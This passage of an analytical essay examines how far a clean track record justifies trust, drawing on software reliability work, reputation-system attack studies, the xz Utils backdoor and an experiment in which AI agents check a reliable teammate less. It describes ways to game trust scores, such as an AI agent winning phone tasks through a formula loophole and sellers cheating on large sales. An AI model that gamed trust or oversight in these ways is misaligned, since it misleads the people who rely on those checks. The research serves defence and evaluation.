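The beta formula behaves the same way. After n clean interactions, it gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m will all go well. A courier with 1,000 clean deliveries has a 0.999 probability of completing the next delivery without a failure, but only about a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one.

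In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With one copy, the wait would be 1.14 million years. With ten copies tested at once, it would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. They add that test budgets for such expensive systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

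Testing would still take too long if testers fixed faults as they found them. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in data from six experimental programs until the predicted failure rate was low enough. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Even for the quickest of the six, finding the last bug would take 45,000 years. These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the trend from the first few bugs would continue.

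Testing takes less time if a system rarely receives inputs in use but can be run quickly in tests. A system that receives one input a month, but that testers can run ten times a second, would need 16 days of testing. The testing time depends on how many inputs the system must handle correctly, so a flight control system that receives ten or more a second would need far longer. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real-time systems can be tested so much faster than they normally run, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one.

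Engineers also estimate failure rates by multiplying small probabilities. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system goes wrong only when at least two fail at once, the system's failure probability is about three in a trillion per input. That holds only if the programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Testing can expose this dependence when failures are frequent. But Butler and Finelli point out that when failures are rare, testers could run the versions together for a century, see no joint failures, and still underestimate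 the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

### Can other evidence close the gap?

One might reply that a sensible trustor never starts from total ignorance. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) make the best case for this reply in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In their main example, doctors have given a new X-ray contrast agent to 167 patients with no serious reactions. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk of a serious reaction at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. Few doctors would consider a risk that high plausible.

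Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior, a curve that describes what the doctors believed before the trial. It is centred on the old agent's risk and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below five times that figure. After the 167 clean cases, the 95% ceiling is only 0.11%. They also show that priors meant to be neutral still affect the result when there are no failures. In this example, the ceiling ranges from 1.8% to almost zero, depending on which of these priors the analyst picks.

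They also warn against treating the ceiling as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule-of-three ceiling as the false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With an estimate based on expert knowledge of the test, it was 5.3%. The ceiling made the test look less reliable, so the baby's risk looked smaller.

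This is a fair criticism of the rule of three, and a good prior helps when the new thing closely resembles an old one with a long record. But the contrast agent needed to match a risk of about one in 700. Littlewood and Strigini tried the same approach on a harder target, asking what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 clean hours, that a program has even odds of running for a million hours. In one solution, the engineer must already give it a 46% chance of lasting that long, and in another, 49.9%. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on what the engineer believed before the test.

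Developers often justify such a belief by saying that their methods have always produced reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini treat each earlier product as one success and get a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one succeeds, the same formula as the trust score for a clean record. Ten successes out of ten still leave one chance in twelve that the next product falls short, and few developers know whether their earlier products met a target of 10⁻⁹. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini judged that the improvement was nowhere near enough.

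They accepted that some systems, such as American telephone switches, were extremely reliable, but argued that nobody could have justified that confidence in the switches before they went into service. Before a large outage in January 1990, the switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year. Engineers knew this because so many switches had been running for so long.

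About twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but these left doubt about whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that checked the answers could recognise a wrong one. Tools for proving software correct had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Some targets had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for an earlier plant.

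Some supporters of Littlewood and Strigini had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim about software reliability could be credible. The two replied that they had never proposed one, and that a single limit for all systems would be absurd. A nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code, while air traffic control involves enormous networks of programs. How much reliability anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the degree of confidence required.

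They added that if they rewrote the paper, the main change would probably be more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claim. That would include taking seriously the probability that a program has no dangerous faults at all. Careful design and proof are better evidence of that than of any particular failure rate, and a faultless program will not fail from a programming error however long it runs. Suppose an engineer thinks a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 10,000 uses. After 1,000 clean uses, the probability that it is perfect rises from 50% to 52.5%. After 30,000, it is about 95%. But this result depends on considering only those two possibilities. If the flawed version might instead fail once in ten million uses, the probability is still close to 50% after 30,000 clean uses. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against choosing a convenient failure rate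 for the flawed version by reporting the least favourable conclusion consistent with the evidence and a few stated beliefs.

Better evidence can also come from tests that are much more likely than ordinary use to provoke a failure. Kaur imagines a team of testers who would draw out a dangerous behaviour 90% of the time if a model were unsafe, and get a false alarm 10% of the time if it were safe. One failed attempt by that team would be as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts, where an unsafe model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often. These percentages are illustrative. To measure real ones, the testers would have to try their methods on a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

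## When does good past behaviour stop predicting future behaviour?

The rule of three and the related calculations assume that the trustee keeps doing the same kind of work with the same chance of failure. That assumption fails when the trustee moves to a different task or different conditions, or when a previously well-behaved trustee decides it now has more to gain by cheating.

### A good score on the wrong task

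A garage has changed the tyres on 95 cars without a complaint. It has also rebuilt five gearboxes, three of which failed within a month. Its pooled record is 97 good outcomes and 3 bad ones, which gives a trust score of 98/102, or 0.96. A specialist has rebuilt ten gearboxes, nine of them successfully, and scores 10/12, or 0.83. A driver with a broken gearbox who goes by the scores will pick the first garage, even though 60% of its rebuilds failed, compared with 10% of the specialist's.

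A score of 0.96 is a fair estimate for the garage's next job if that job is as likely to be a tyre change as the last hundred were. Counting the two kinds of job separately gives the garage 96/97, or 0.99, for tyre changes and 3/7, or 0.43, for gearbox rebuilds. If it had never rebuilt a gearbox, its gearbox score would be 1/2, the same as for a garage with no record, however many tyres it had changed.

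A common remedy, which *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (2013) describes, is to keep a separate rating for each context. *ReputationPro* (2013) does this for online sellers, with separate trust values for different product categories, price ranges and periods. A buyer can then see, for example, that a seller earned all its excellent ratings on items under $20.

Rating each kind of job separately leaves less data for each rating, and none for a new kind of job. After 100 clean jobs, a trustor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. If those jobs were ten each of ten different kinds, the trustor can only be 95% confident that the rate for each kind is below about 26%. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean jobs, or three million if ten kinds of job each need their own record.

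Some trust models use a device's record on related tasks to predict how it will perform on a new one. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017), a paper on networks of connected devices, splits each task into characteristics. If a phone has supplied reliable location data for one task, images for another and speed readings for a third, a trustor can estimate how well it will monitor traffic, which requires all three. The estimate leaves out any failure that appears only when the phone has to combine them.

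Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, examine when separate scores and borrowing are worthwhile for AI agents with different skills. For two skills, their formula is

score on target skill = (n × o + β × m × u) / (n + β × m)

In this formula, n is the number of attempts at the target skill and o is their average result, while m and u are the same figures for the other skill. The coupling β sets how much the other skill counts, from β = 0, which keeps the skills separate, to β = 1, which pools them completely.

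In a simulation of 12 agents with very different strengths and one observation per skill, borrowing from related skills reduced the average loss due to choosing the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107 on a 0-to-1 scale. The advantage disappeared as observations accumulated. A single score was good enough when the agents were similar. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing by a fixed amount led to worse choices.

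Xia and Wang also looked at published results for 14 real agents on 168 tasks in apps such as those for phone calls, payments and music. The best single agent completed 48.8% of the tasks, while picking the best agent for each app would have completed 54.2%. That modest gain is probably overstated, because the same results were used to pick the agents and to grade the picks.

Borrowing also gives a cheat an opening. If an agent has never attempted the target skill, n is 0 and the formula reduces to

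score on target skill = (β × m × u) / (β × m) = u

The coupling β and the number of attempts both cancel out, so a single perfect result at taking notes earns an agent a perfect score for phone tasks, even when β is very small. When Xia and Wang added such an agent to their data with β = 0.1, it won the phone tasks though it had no competence at them, and the loss rose from 0 to 0.94.

Capping the evidence an agent could build up on easy tasks did not help, since one result was enough. Refusing to borrow evidence from other skills for any agent that had never tried the target skill removed the loss. But an attacker can get around this rule by failing at the target skill once. With 24 perfect results on other skills and β = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4/3.4, or 0.71, and with 100 it gives 0.91.

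### Cashing in a reputation

A trustee can also fail at a task it is able to do. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and by making honest sales. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that reputation is an asset a seller can use up in one lucrative fraud.

According to Police1 (2001), two of the men had bought the painting in a second-hand shop and forged the initials of the painter Richard Diebenkorn on it. CBS News reported that prosecutors accused the three of making more than 50 fake bids, which raised the price from 30 cents to $135,505 before a Dutch buyer bid. Jøsang and Ismail write that the sale failed because the buyer became suspicious, but according to both news reports, eBay cancelled it after finding that the sellers' side had been bidding.

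 The clue in that version was a $4,500 bid from one of the sellers, which had no effect on anyone's ratings.

### Sellers who study the system

Researchers have often tested trust models against sellers who cheat at random, which suits a formula that treats outcomes as coin tosses. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) programmed sellers to cheat more cleverly.

The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers: 250 honest sellers, 250 who cheated on half of their sales at random, and 250 who followed a cheating strategy. All sellers charged the same price for the same product. An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit, while a seller who cheated shipped nothing and kept the full price, so one fraud earned as much as four honest sales of the same value. Buyers found out after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, and they always reported the truth. Each run lasted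 1,000 days, and the results cover only the second half, to give buyers time to learn.

Kerr and Cohen tested five systems, one at a time, including the beta reputation system and TRAVOS. In a third, by Tran and Cohen, buyers learn only from their own purchases. A fourth, by Yu and Singh, lets buyers consult others when they have too little experience of their own, and represents ignorance separately from distrust. The fifth, Basic Trunits, is an earlier design by Kerr and Cohen that gives each seller a balance of trust units. To make a sale, sellers must have enough units to set aside an amount proportional to its value. They gain units by being honest and lose the units they set aside if they cheat.

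The table gives the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's. Above 100%, cheating pays better than honesty.

| Cheating strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random on half of sales | 121.9% | 62.9% | 57.6% | 82.4% | 0.0% |
| Honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | 146.3% | 126.2% | 225.1% | 199.9% | 35.3% |
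| Honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, open a new account | 138.7% | 59.2% | 73.8% | 269.7% | 101.2% |
| Always cheat, and keep opening new accounts | 5,573.4% | 229.0% | 310.0% | 263.4% | 291.7% |
| All three deliberate strategies at once | 6,765.1% | 288.3% | 613.0% | 723.4% | 577.7% |

Under the beta system, sellers who cheat at random earn 62.9% of an honest seller's profit, but sellers who are honest on small sales and cheat on large ones earn 126.2%. A test that included only random cheats would therefore miss this weakness, which Kerr and Cohen call value imbalance. A $5 sale and a $500 sale each add one to the count, so a seller can build a good score on small sales and then use it to cheat on the large ones, where cheating brings in the most.

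TRAVOS did much worse than the beta system here, at 225.1%, although it uses the same basic formula. A TRAVOS buyer who has had enough good purchases from a seller stops asking other buyers, and so misses their warnings when the seller starts to cheat. Its caution about other buyers' reports is useful when people lie, but everyone in this market told the truth, so the caution only delayed good information.

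Basic Trunits held the same cheats to 35.3% because a seller loses more trust units for a large fraud than for a small one. Other systems can get part of this benefit by weighting feedback by transaction value, as Jøsang and Ismail had already suggested. If a seller makes 99 honest sales at $10 and then takes $1,000 for a laptop that never arrives, the ordinary beta score falls from 0.99 to 0.98. If every $10 counts as one outcome, it falls to 100/201, or about 0.50.

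A drop in the weighted score after the fraud would put off the next buyer, but that score was also 0.99 when the first victim paid for the laptop. Basic Trunits can stop even the first large fraud, as long as the units a seller has earned on $10 sales do not cover a $1,000 sale.

It did badly against new accounts, however. Every newcomer receives some units to start with, so a cheat can spend them on fraud, abandon the account and open another. Sellers who did this earned 291.7% of an honest seller's profit, and those who combined all three strategies earned 577.7%. The sellers who combined strategies didn't need to know which system the market used, because they ran each strategy from separate accounts. The accounts whose strategy failed made few sales.

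New accounts worked partly because these sellers advertised every product, including ones they could not supply. Their offers crowded out the honest ones, so buyers rarely found a seller worth returning to. In another test, some sellers offered their goods through many accounts at once. They earned 307.3% against the beta system and 520.6% against Basic Trunits without cheating any buyers.

The exact percentages depend on a harsh market, where two thirds of the sellers were dishonest or manipulative and anyone could open an account for free. Kerr and Cohen also chose the cheats' settings arbitrarily and reported one run per system. They point out that although a successful attack proves a weakness exists, a failed attack doesn't prove the system is safe. Checking identities would make new accounts much harder to exploit, but a seller could still use a single account to be honest on small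 sales and cheat on large ones.

### Cheating faster than the news spreads

The 14-day wait in that market created a reputation lag, during which a seller can keep cheating before the first victims have anything to report. Exploiting this lag was not profitable against the beta system (59.2%), because buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to newcomers. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, studied how much an attacker could gain from the lag under more favourable conditions.

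They simulated 400 users who pass news about one attacker through a social network. Each user keeps dealing with the attacker until the cheats that user knows about outnumber the honest deals by five. If news travelled instantly, an attacker who had made 64 honest deals could cheat 69 times in total before everyone refused. With a delay, the limit is 69 times for each user:

400 × (64 + 5) = 27,600

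An attacker can approach this limit by making all the honest deals first, waiting until everyone has heard about them, and then cheating as fast as possible. Mixing the honest deals in among the cheats allowed only about one extra cheat per honest deal. Waiting at random moments made the attacker's results slightly worse, because news of the cheats spread during the wait along with news of the honest deals.

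The attacker's speed mattered most. A slow attacker did little better than one facing users who shared news instantly. Success rose steeply around the point where the attacker acted as often as all the users together exchanged news, but it came close to its limit only when the attacker was far faster than that. Sirur and Muller concede that such speed may be unrealistic where news travels quickly, but consider it possible where news takes days or weeks to spread. They recommend shortening that delay or limiting how fast anyone can make transactions. Both recommendations follow from the model, though Sirur and Muller did not test specific defences.

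### Catching a repeat offender

Some cheats stay in the market and cheat only occasionally. In *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, Salehi-Abari and White describe a seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month. The beta formula gives that seller a trust score of 981/1,002, or about 0.98.

In one simulation, a con-man repeatedly cheated once after a fixed number of good interactions. He had 400 interactions with an agent that used one of three older trust models, and under each model the agent could end up trusting him. Under one of them, Regret, a con-man who cheated after every 40 good interactions settled at a trust value of 0.95, on a scale from −1 to 1. That value correctly describes his average behaviour, but he can save the one bad interaction in 41 for when he gains most from it.

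Salehi-Abari and White changed the Yu and Singh model so that after each betrayal, the next one lowers trust more and good behaviour raises it more slowly. At first, a good interaction closes 5% of the gap between the current trust value and 1. The first betrayal halves this to 2.5%. Good behaviour gradually restores the rate, but more slowly after every further betrayal. The new rule eventually marked the con-man as untrustworthy at every interval they tried, from 5 to 40 good interactions between betrayals, though longer intervals delayed detection.

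The rule is not designed to identify a con-man before the first con, so it offers no protection against a single catastrophic one. It also can't distinguish deliberate failures from accidental ones, so an honest trustee that fails by accident about once in 41 interactions would have a record similar to the con-man's and be treated similarly.

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, describes another drawback of harsher penalties. A score that reacts strongly to bad reports punishes cheats quickly, but it also lets a group of liars ruin an honest trustee's reputation. Cheats can also work in teams, with some members rebuilding their reputations while others exploit theirs. None of the surveyed systems could withstand every attack the paper lists.

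### The last sale

These trust systems all punish cheating by taking away future business, which doesn't deter a seller who is about to leave. Kerr and Cohen call this the exit problem. At the 25% profit margin in their market, a seller with sales of $1,000 a week earns $250 by being honest and $1,000 by cheating everyone for a week. If cheating ends the business, a seller who would otherwise have stayed for a year loses money overall, but one who was going to close at the end of that week anyway gains $750.

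A trustor would like to know which kind of seller this is. By Bayes' rule, the record changes the odds as follows:

odds of leaving, given the record = prior odds of leaving × P(record | leaving) / P(record | staying)

A seller who plans to cheat on sale 1,001 and disappear has as much reason to handle the first 1,000 honestly as a seller who plans to stay. Both are equally likely to produce a clean record, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record does not change the odds that the seller plans to cheat. The same is true of 10,000 clean sales if the cheating is planned for later. Weighting sales by value or forgetting old outcomes doesn't help, because both methods only reweight the same clean sales. A seller may also decide to leave after the last recorded sale, in which case no plan existed during the period the record covers.

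A seller who plans to cheat and then leave the market can profit more with a better record, since it attracts more buyers and larger orders. Basic Trunits has the same problem, because trust units are worth nothing to a seller who is leaving. Buyers need protection that doesn't depend on the record, such as a deposit that the seller loses by cheating.

### Two years of good work on xz Utils

XZ Utils is a free data-compression package that many Linux systems depend on. For years, a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of the project. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021. The following spring, accounts that were probably fake began complaining about slow progress and pressing Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that it was an unpaid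 hobby and that long-term mental health issues had limited his time for it.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February 2024 he or she added a backdoor hidden in files that looked like ordinary test data. On some widely used versions of Linux, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on a machine without logging in.

According to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects. Lasse Collin, the XZ Utils maintainer, relied on personal judgement, not a trust score, but 500 good outcomes would have given Jia Tan a beta score of 0.998 just before the attack. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) counts only eight malicious changes in 2.6 years of involvement. Adding all eight to the record as bad outcomes would lower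 the score to 0.98.

The case also involved a change of task. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan had contributed mainly documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny, rather than program code. That work helped Jia Tan gain control over releases, where one bad file could do enormous damage. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this kind of credibility easier to build, and suggest crediting automated changes to the tool rather than to the person who ran it.

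Such a contributor is hard to spot early. Przymus and Durieux list warning signs, such as a sudden growth in expertise or an unusual amount of time spent on the project, but keen, honest volunteers often show them too. *Beneath the Mask* (2025), which looks for malicious personas in contribution data, reports that nobody had previously tried to automatically detect behaviour like Jia Tan's in other projects.

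Checking the software itself does not require guessing a contributor's motives. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting said trust in open-source software rests on the source code and the process that delivers it. In the xz attack, the script that activated the backdoor was in the release package but not in the public source repository. Building directly from the repository would have left the script out, and Arch Linux switched to doing so on the day the backdoor was discovered. Building from the repository would not stop an attacker who put the whole backdoor there and got it past the reviewers.

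Luck played a large part in the discovery. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processor time, investigated, and reported the backdoor on 28 March 2024, about five weeks after its release. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable releases, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. Collin then had to review almost three years of Jia Tan's work, including the changes that had earned trust.

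## Does a good record make people and AI agents stop checking?

People usually inspect less of a supplier's work once they trust the supplier. This saves time, but it also makes them less likely to record the next fault and correct the trust score.

Suppose a bookkeeper makes a mistake on one invoice in 100. An employer who checks 1,000 invoices will find about ten mistakes, which gives a score of 991/1,002, or 0.989. An employer who checks only 100 of the 1,000 and counts the rest as correct will find about one mistake, which gives a score of 0.998. The bookkeeper is no better, but the higher score seems to justify even fewer checks. Leaving the unchecked invoices out of the record removes this bias, but then the record has 100 outcomes instead of 1,000.

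Rarer mistakes stay hidden for longer. If the bookkeeper pays a fraudulent invoice once in 10,000, an employer who checks every invoice will first catch one after about 10,000 invoices on average, while an employer who checks a tenth of them will first catch one after about 100,000.

A house fire is recorded whether or not anyone was checking. This feedback loop matters more for failures that stay hidden, like the xz backdoor, and for the small faults that come before a disaster, like a van battery that overheats without catching fire.

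### Learning about rare losses from experience

People tend to neglect rare losses even when they have good reason to look for them, as experiments of the kind Taleb cites have found. Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions…*, had people choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons and learn from the results. In one problem, people always lost 3 points when they pressed the first button. When they pressed the second, they lost 32 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. The second button was worse on average, losing 3.2 points per press, but people chose it 60% of the time over 400 rounds. In another problem, people chose an 80% chance of winning 4 points over a certain 3 points 63% of the time. In an earlier experiment where people were told the odds, only 20% took that gamble.

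Blavatskyy (2003), in a *Note* on these experiments, suggests that people pick whichever button gives the better result more often. This rule matches the majority choice in seven of the eight problems he reviews. In the eighth it predicts a tie, and people split 49% to 51%. Like a count of good and bad outcomes, the rule ignores the size of a loss.

Making hundreds of choices might itself have caused the effect. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this by giving 50 students written descriptions of the odds. Another 50 could try each button as often as they liked, without winning or losing anything, before making one choice that counted. Each student faced three of the six problems below. In every row, the first option is better on average.

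| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
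| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third row most resembles a trust problem. Only 36% of the students who read the odds risked the large loss, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that parents and doctors may disagree about vaccines for a similar reason. Parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, while few doctors have seen it happen.

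One cause is that people stop looking too soon. The students typically pressed the buttons 15 times in total, or about seven times per button, and someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of missing an outcome that occurs a tenth of the time. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability predicted. In the third problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

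Students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's presses predicted the final choice 75% of the time, and the first half 59%. A trust model with a forgetting factor favors recent results in the same way, and both can give too little weight to a rare event because it has seldom happened recently.

Fox and Hadar objected that unlucky samples could account for the discrepancy, according to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). Someone who has never seen the large loss isn't giving it too little weight. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) ran an experiment that avoids this objection. Over 100 rounds, 24 students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. After each round, the screen showed the results of both options, so every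 student saw the large loss all 15 times it occurred.

In the second half of the experiment, the students put the chance of the large loss at 27% on average, although they had seen it in only about 16% of rounds. Their estimates implied an average loss of 5.4 points per press of the risky button, but they still chose it 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 overestimated the probability of the loss while choosing as if they had underestimated it, so seeing too few losses can't fully explain their choices.

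These experiments used small stakes and fairly common events. The 20-point loss cost a student less than four US cents, and the "rare" outcomes happened 2.5% to 20% of the time. The gap between belief and choice hardly matters for a failure that happens once in 100,000 interactions, because almost nobody will have seen one.

### The hot stove effect

Early bad luck can also distort a record. Suppose a courier succeeds on 95% of its deliveries but fails on its first one for a new customer. Its beta score with that customer is 1/3, lower than the 1/2 of a courier the customer has never tried. The customer goes elsewhere, so the score never recovers. A second courier, which succeeds only half the time but succeeds on its first delivery, scores 2/3 and gets more work, so the customer soon learns how unreliable it is.

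Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after the idea that someone who burns a hand on a hot stove will never touch a cold one either. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that people and organisations avoid risk and change because of their character. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the theory to learners who choose a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it.

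The effect makes customers too pessimistic about some couriers, because they stop using a courier with a bad score and so don't collect better evidence. When faults are hidden, customers can instead be too optimistic. A good score keeps the courier in business but stops customers from asking about its vans, so they can overestimate the vans' safety for years. An early bad experience rarely protects customers from a disaster either, because a rare disaster seldom happens on the first few deliveries.

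### Missing rare faults while still checking

Even a trustor who keeps checking may get worse at it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people searching images become disturbingly inaccurate when there is seldom anything to find. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1% of searches instead of 50%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a search game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

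Professionals make the same mistake. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). The radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers than when they looked for the same cancers in a session where cancer was common.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute most of the effect to searchers demanding more evidence before they report a target. Feedback can make this worse, because when targets are rare it mostly confirms that "nothing there" was the right answer, and searchers become readier to give it. An inspector who passes one good delivery after another gets much the same feedback.

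Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of these misses are hasty responses rather than failures to see the target, and that people correct them if they have the chance. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that when other researchers made people wait before answering, they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

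Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They added 50 searches with a known target to 250 ordinary ones and told people afterwards where the target was. People then found more of the real targets, but in a later experiment the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Many countries require airports to use a similar system, which projects images of guns and explosives into X-rays of luggage. The system may do little to help screeners find a kind of weapon that nobody thought to include in the images.

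The effects of fewer checks and poorer checks compound. An inspector who examines every job and misses 10% of faults catches 90% of them. If trust leads the inspector to examine only one job in ten, and the rarity of faults leads them to miss 40% of the faults in those jobs, they catch 6% of all faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 jobs would then be caught for the first time after about 167,000 jobs on average, instead of about 11,000.

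*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of people supervising automated systems. Both experts and novices became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not eliminate the problem. People also followed an imperfect decision aid's wrong advice and overlooked problems it failed to flag, even after training or instructions intended to prevent this.

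An AI tool's omissions can add to the problem. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four AI models descriptions of chest scans that contained both a lung nodule and a more urgent danger, such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the danger nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported the danger in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. The experiment did not involve past performance, but a doctor who has learned to rely on such a tool may not look for what it leaves out.

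### Six AI models in an escape room

AI agents can also check less when a partner has a good record. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured agents' trust by how much they paid to check their teammates' work.

Four agents play a series of escape-room games. Each agent has its own arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together form a password. Agents can see who has endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. The right password frees every surviving agent. A wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, a random agent dies. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and agents that die score zero.

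Three of the agents ran on the same language model. The fourth, D, followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. The game never announced D's mistakes, so the other agents could discover one only if somebody checked and got a different answer, or if a volunteer died.

Some models check more often than others from the start, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that kept no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, including checks on teammates other than D.

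| Model | No memory, D correct | Memory, D always correct | Change | Memory, D wrong in first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

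Four models cut their checks by roughly 60–85% when D was always right. One Opus agent justified this by writing that games 3 to 10 had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". But eight games without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 31%.

After a mistake in the first game, Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked more than they did with a perfect partner, but the mistake made no difference to Sonnet's total. Sonnet's checks did rise, to 2.87 per game, when D failed twice after three good games. After one early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D's puzzle, up from 7% without memory, while the two Claude models continued to check the whole team.

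Two mistakes in a row had a stronger effect than two spread apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, Sonnet aimed 24% at D, about the same as after a single mistake. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. A plain beta score would be 0.77 after eleven games in both cases. A forgetting factor of 0.9 would make the score slightly lower for the spread-out mistakes, because one of them is more recent.

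This difference is smaller than it looks, partly because the average for the spread-out mistakes includes games 2 to 4, when D had failed only once. The total number of checks also barely changed, so the timing affected whom the agents checked much more than how often.

### When does it pay to stop checking?

In this game, trusting D usually led to higher scores. GPT-5.1, which checked least when D was reliable, had the highest score in all six conditions, from 3.80 coins per agent with a perfect partner to 2.60 when D failed three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust D, had the lowest score in all six. In the games with an unreliable D, 44% of Gemini's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's, and 99% of the deaths among Gemini's agents happened because nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring as much checking as possible is not a safety policy.

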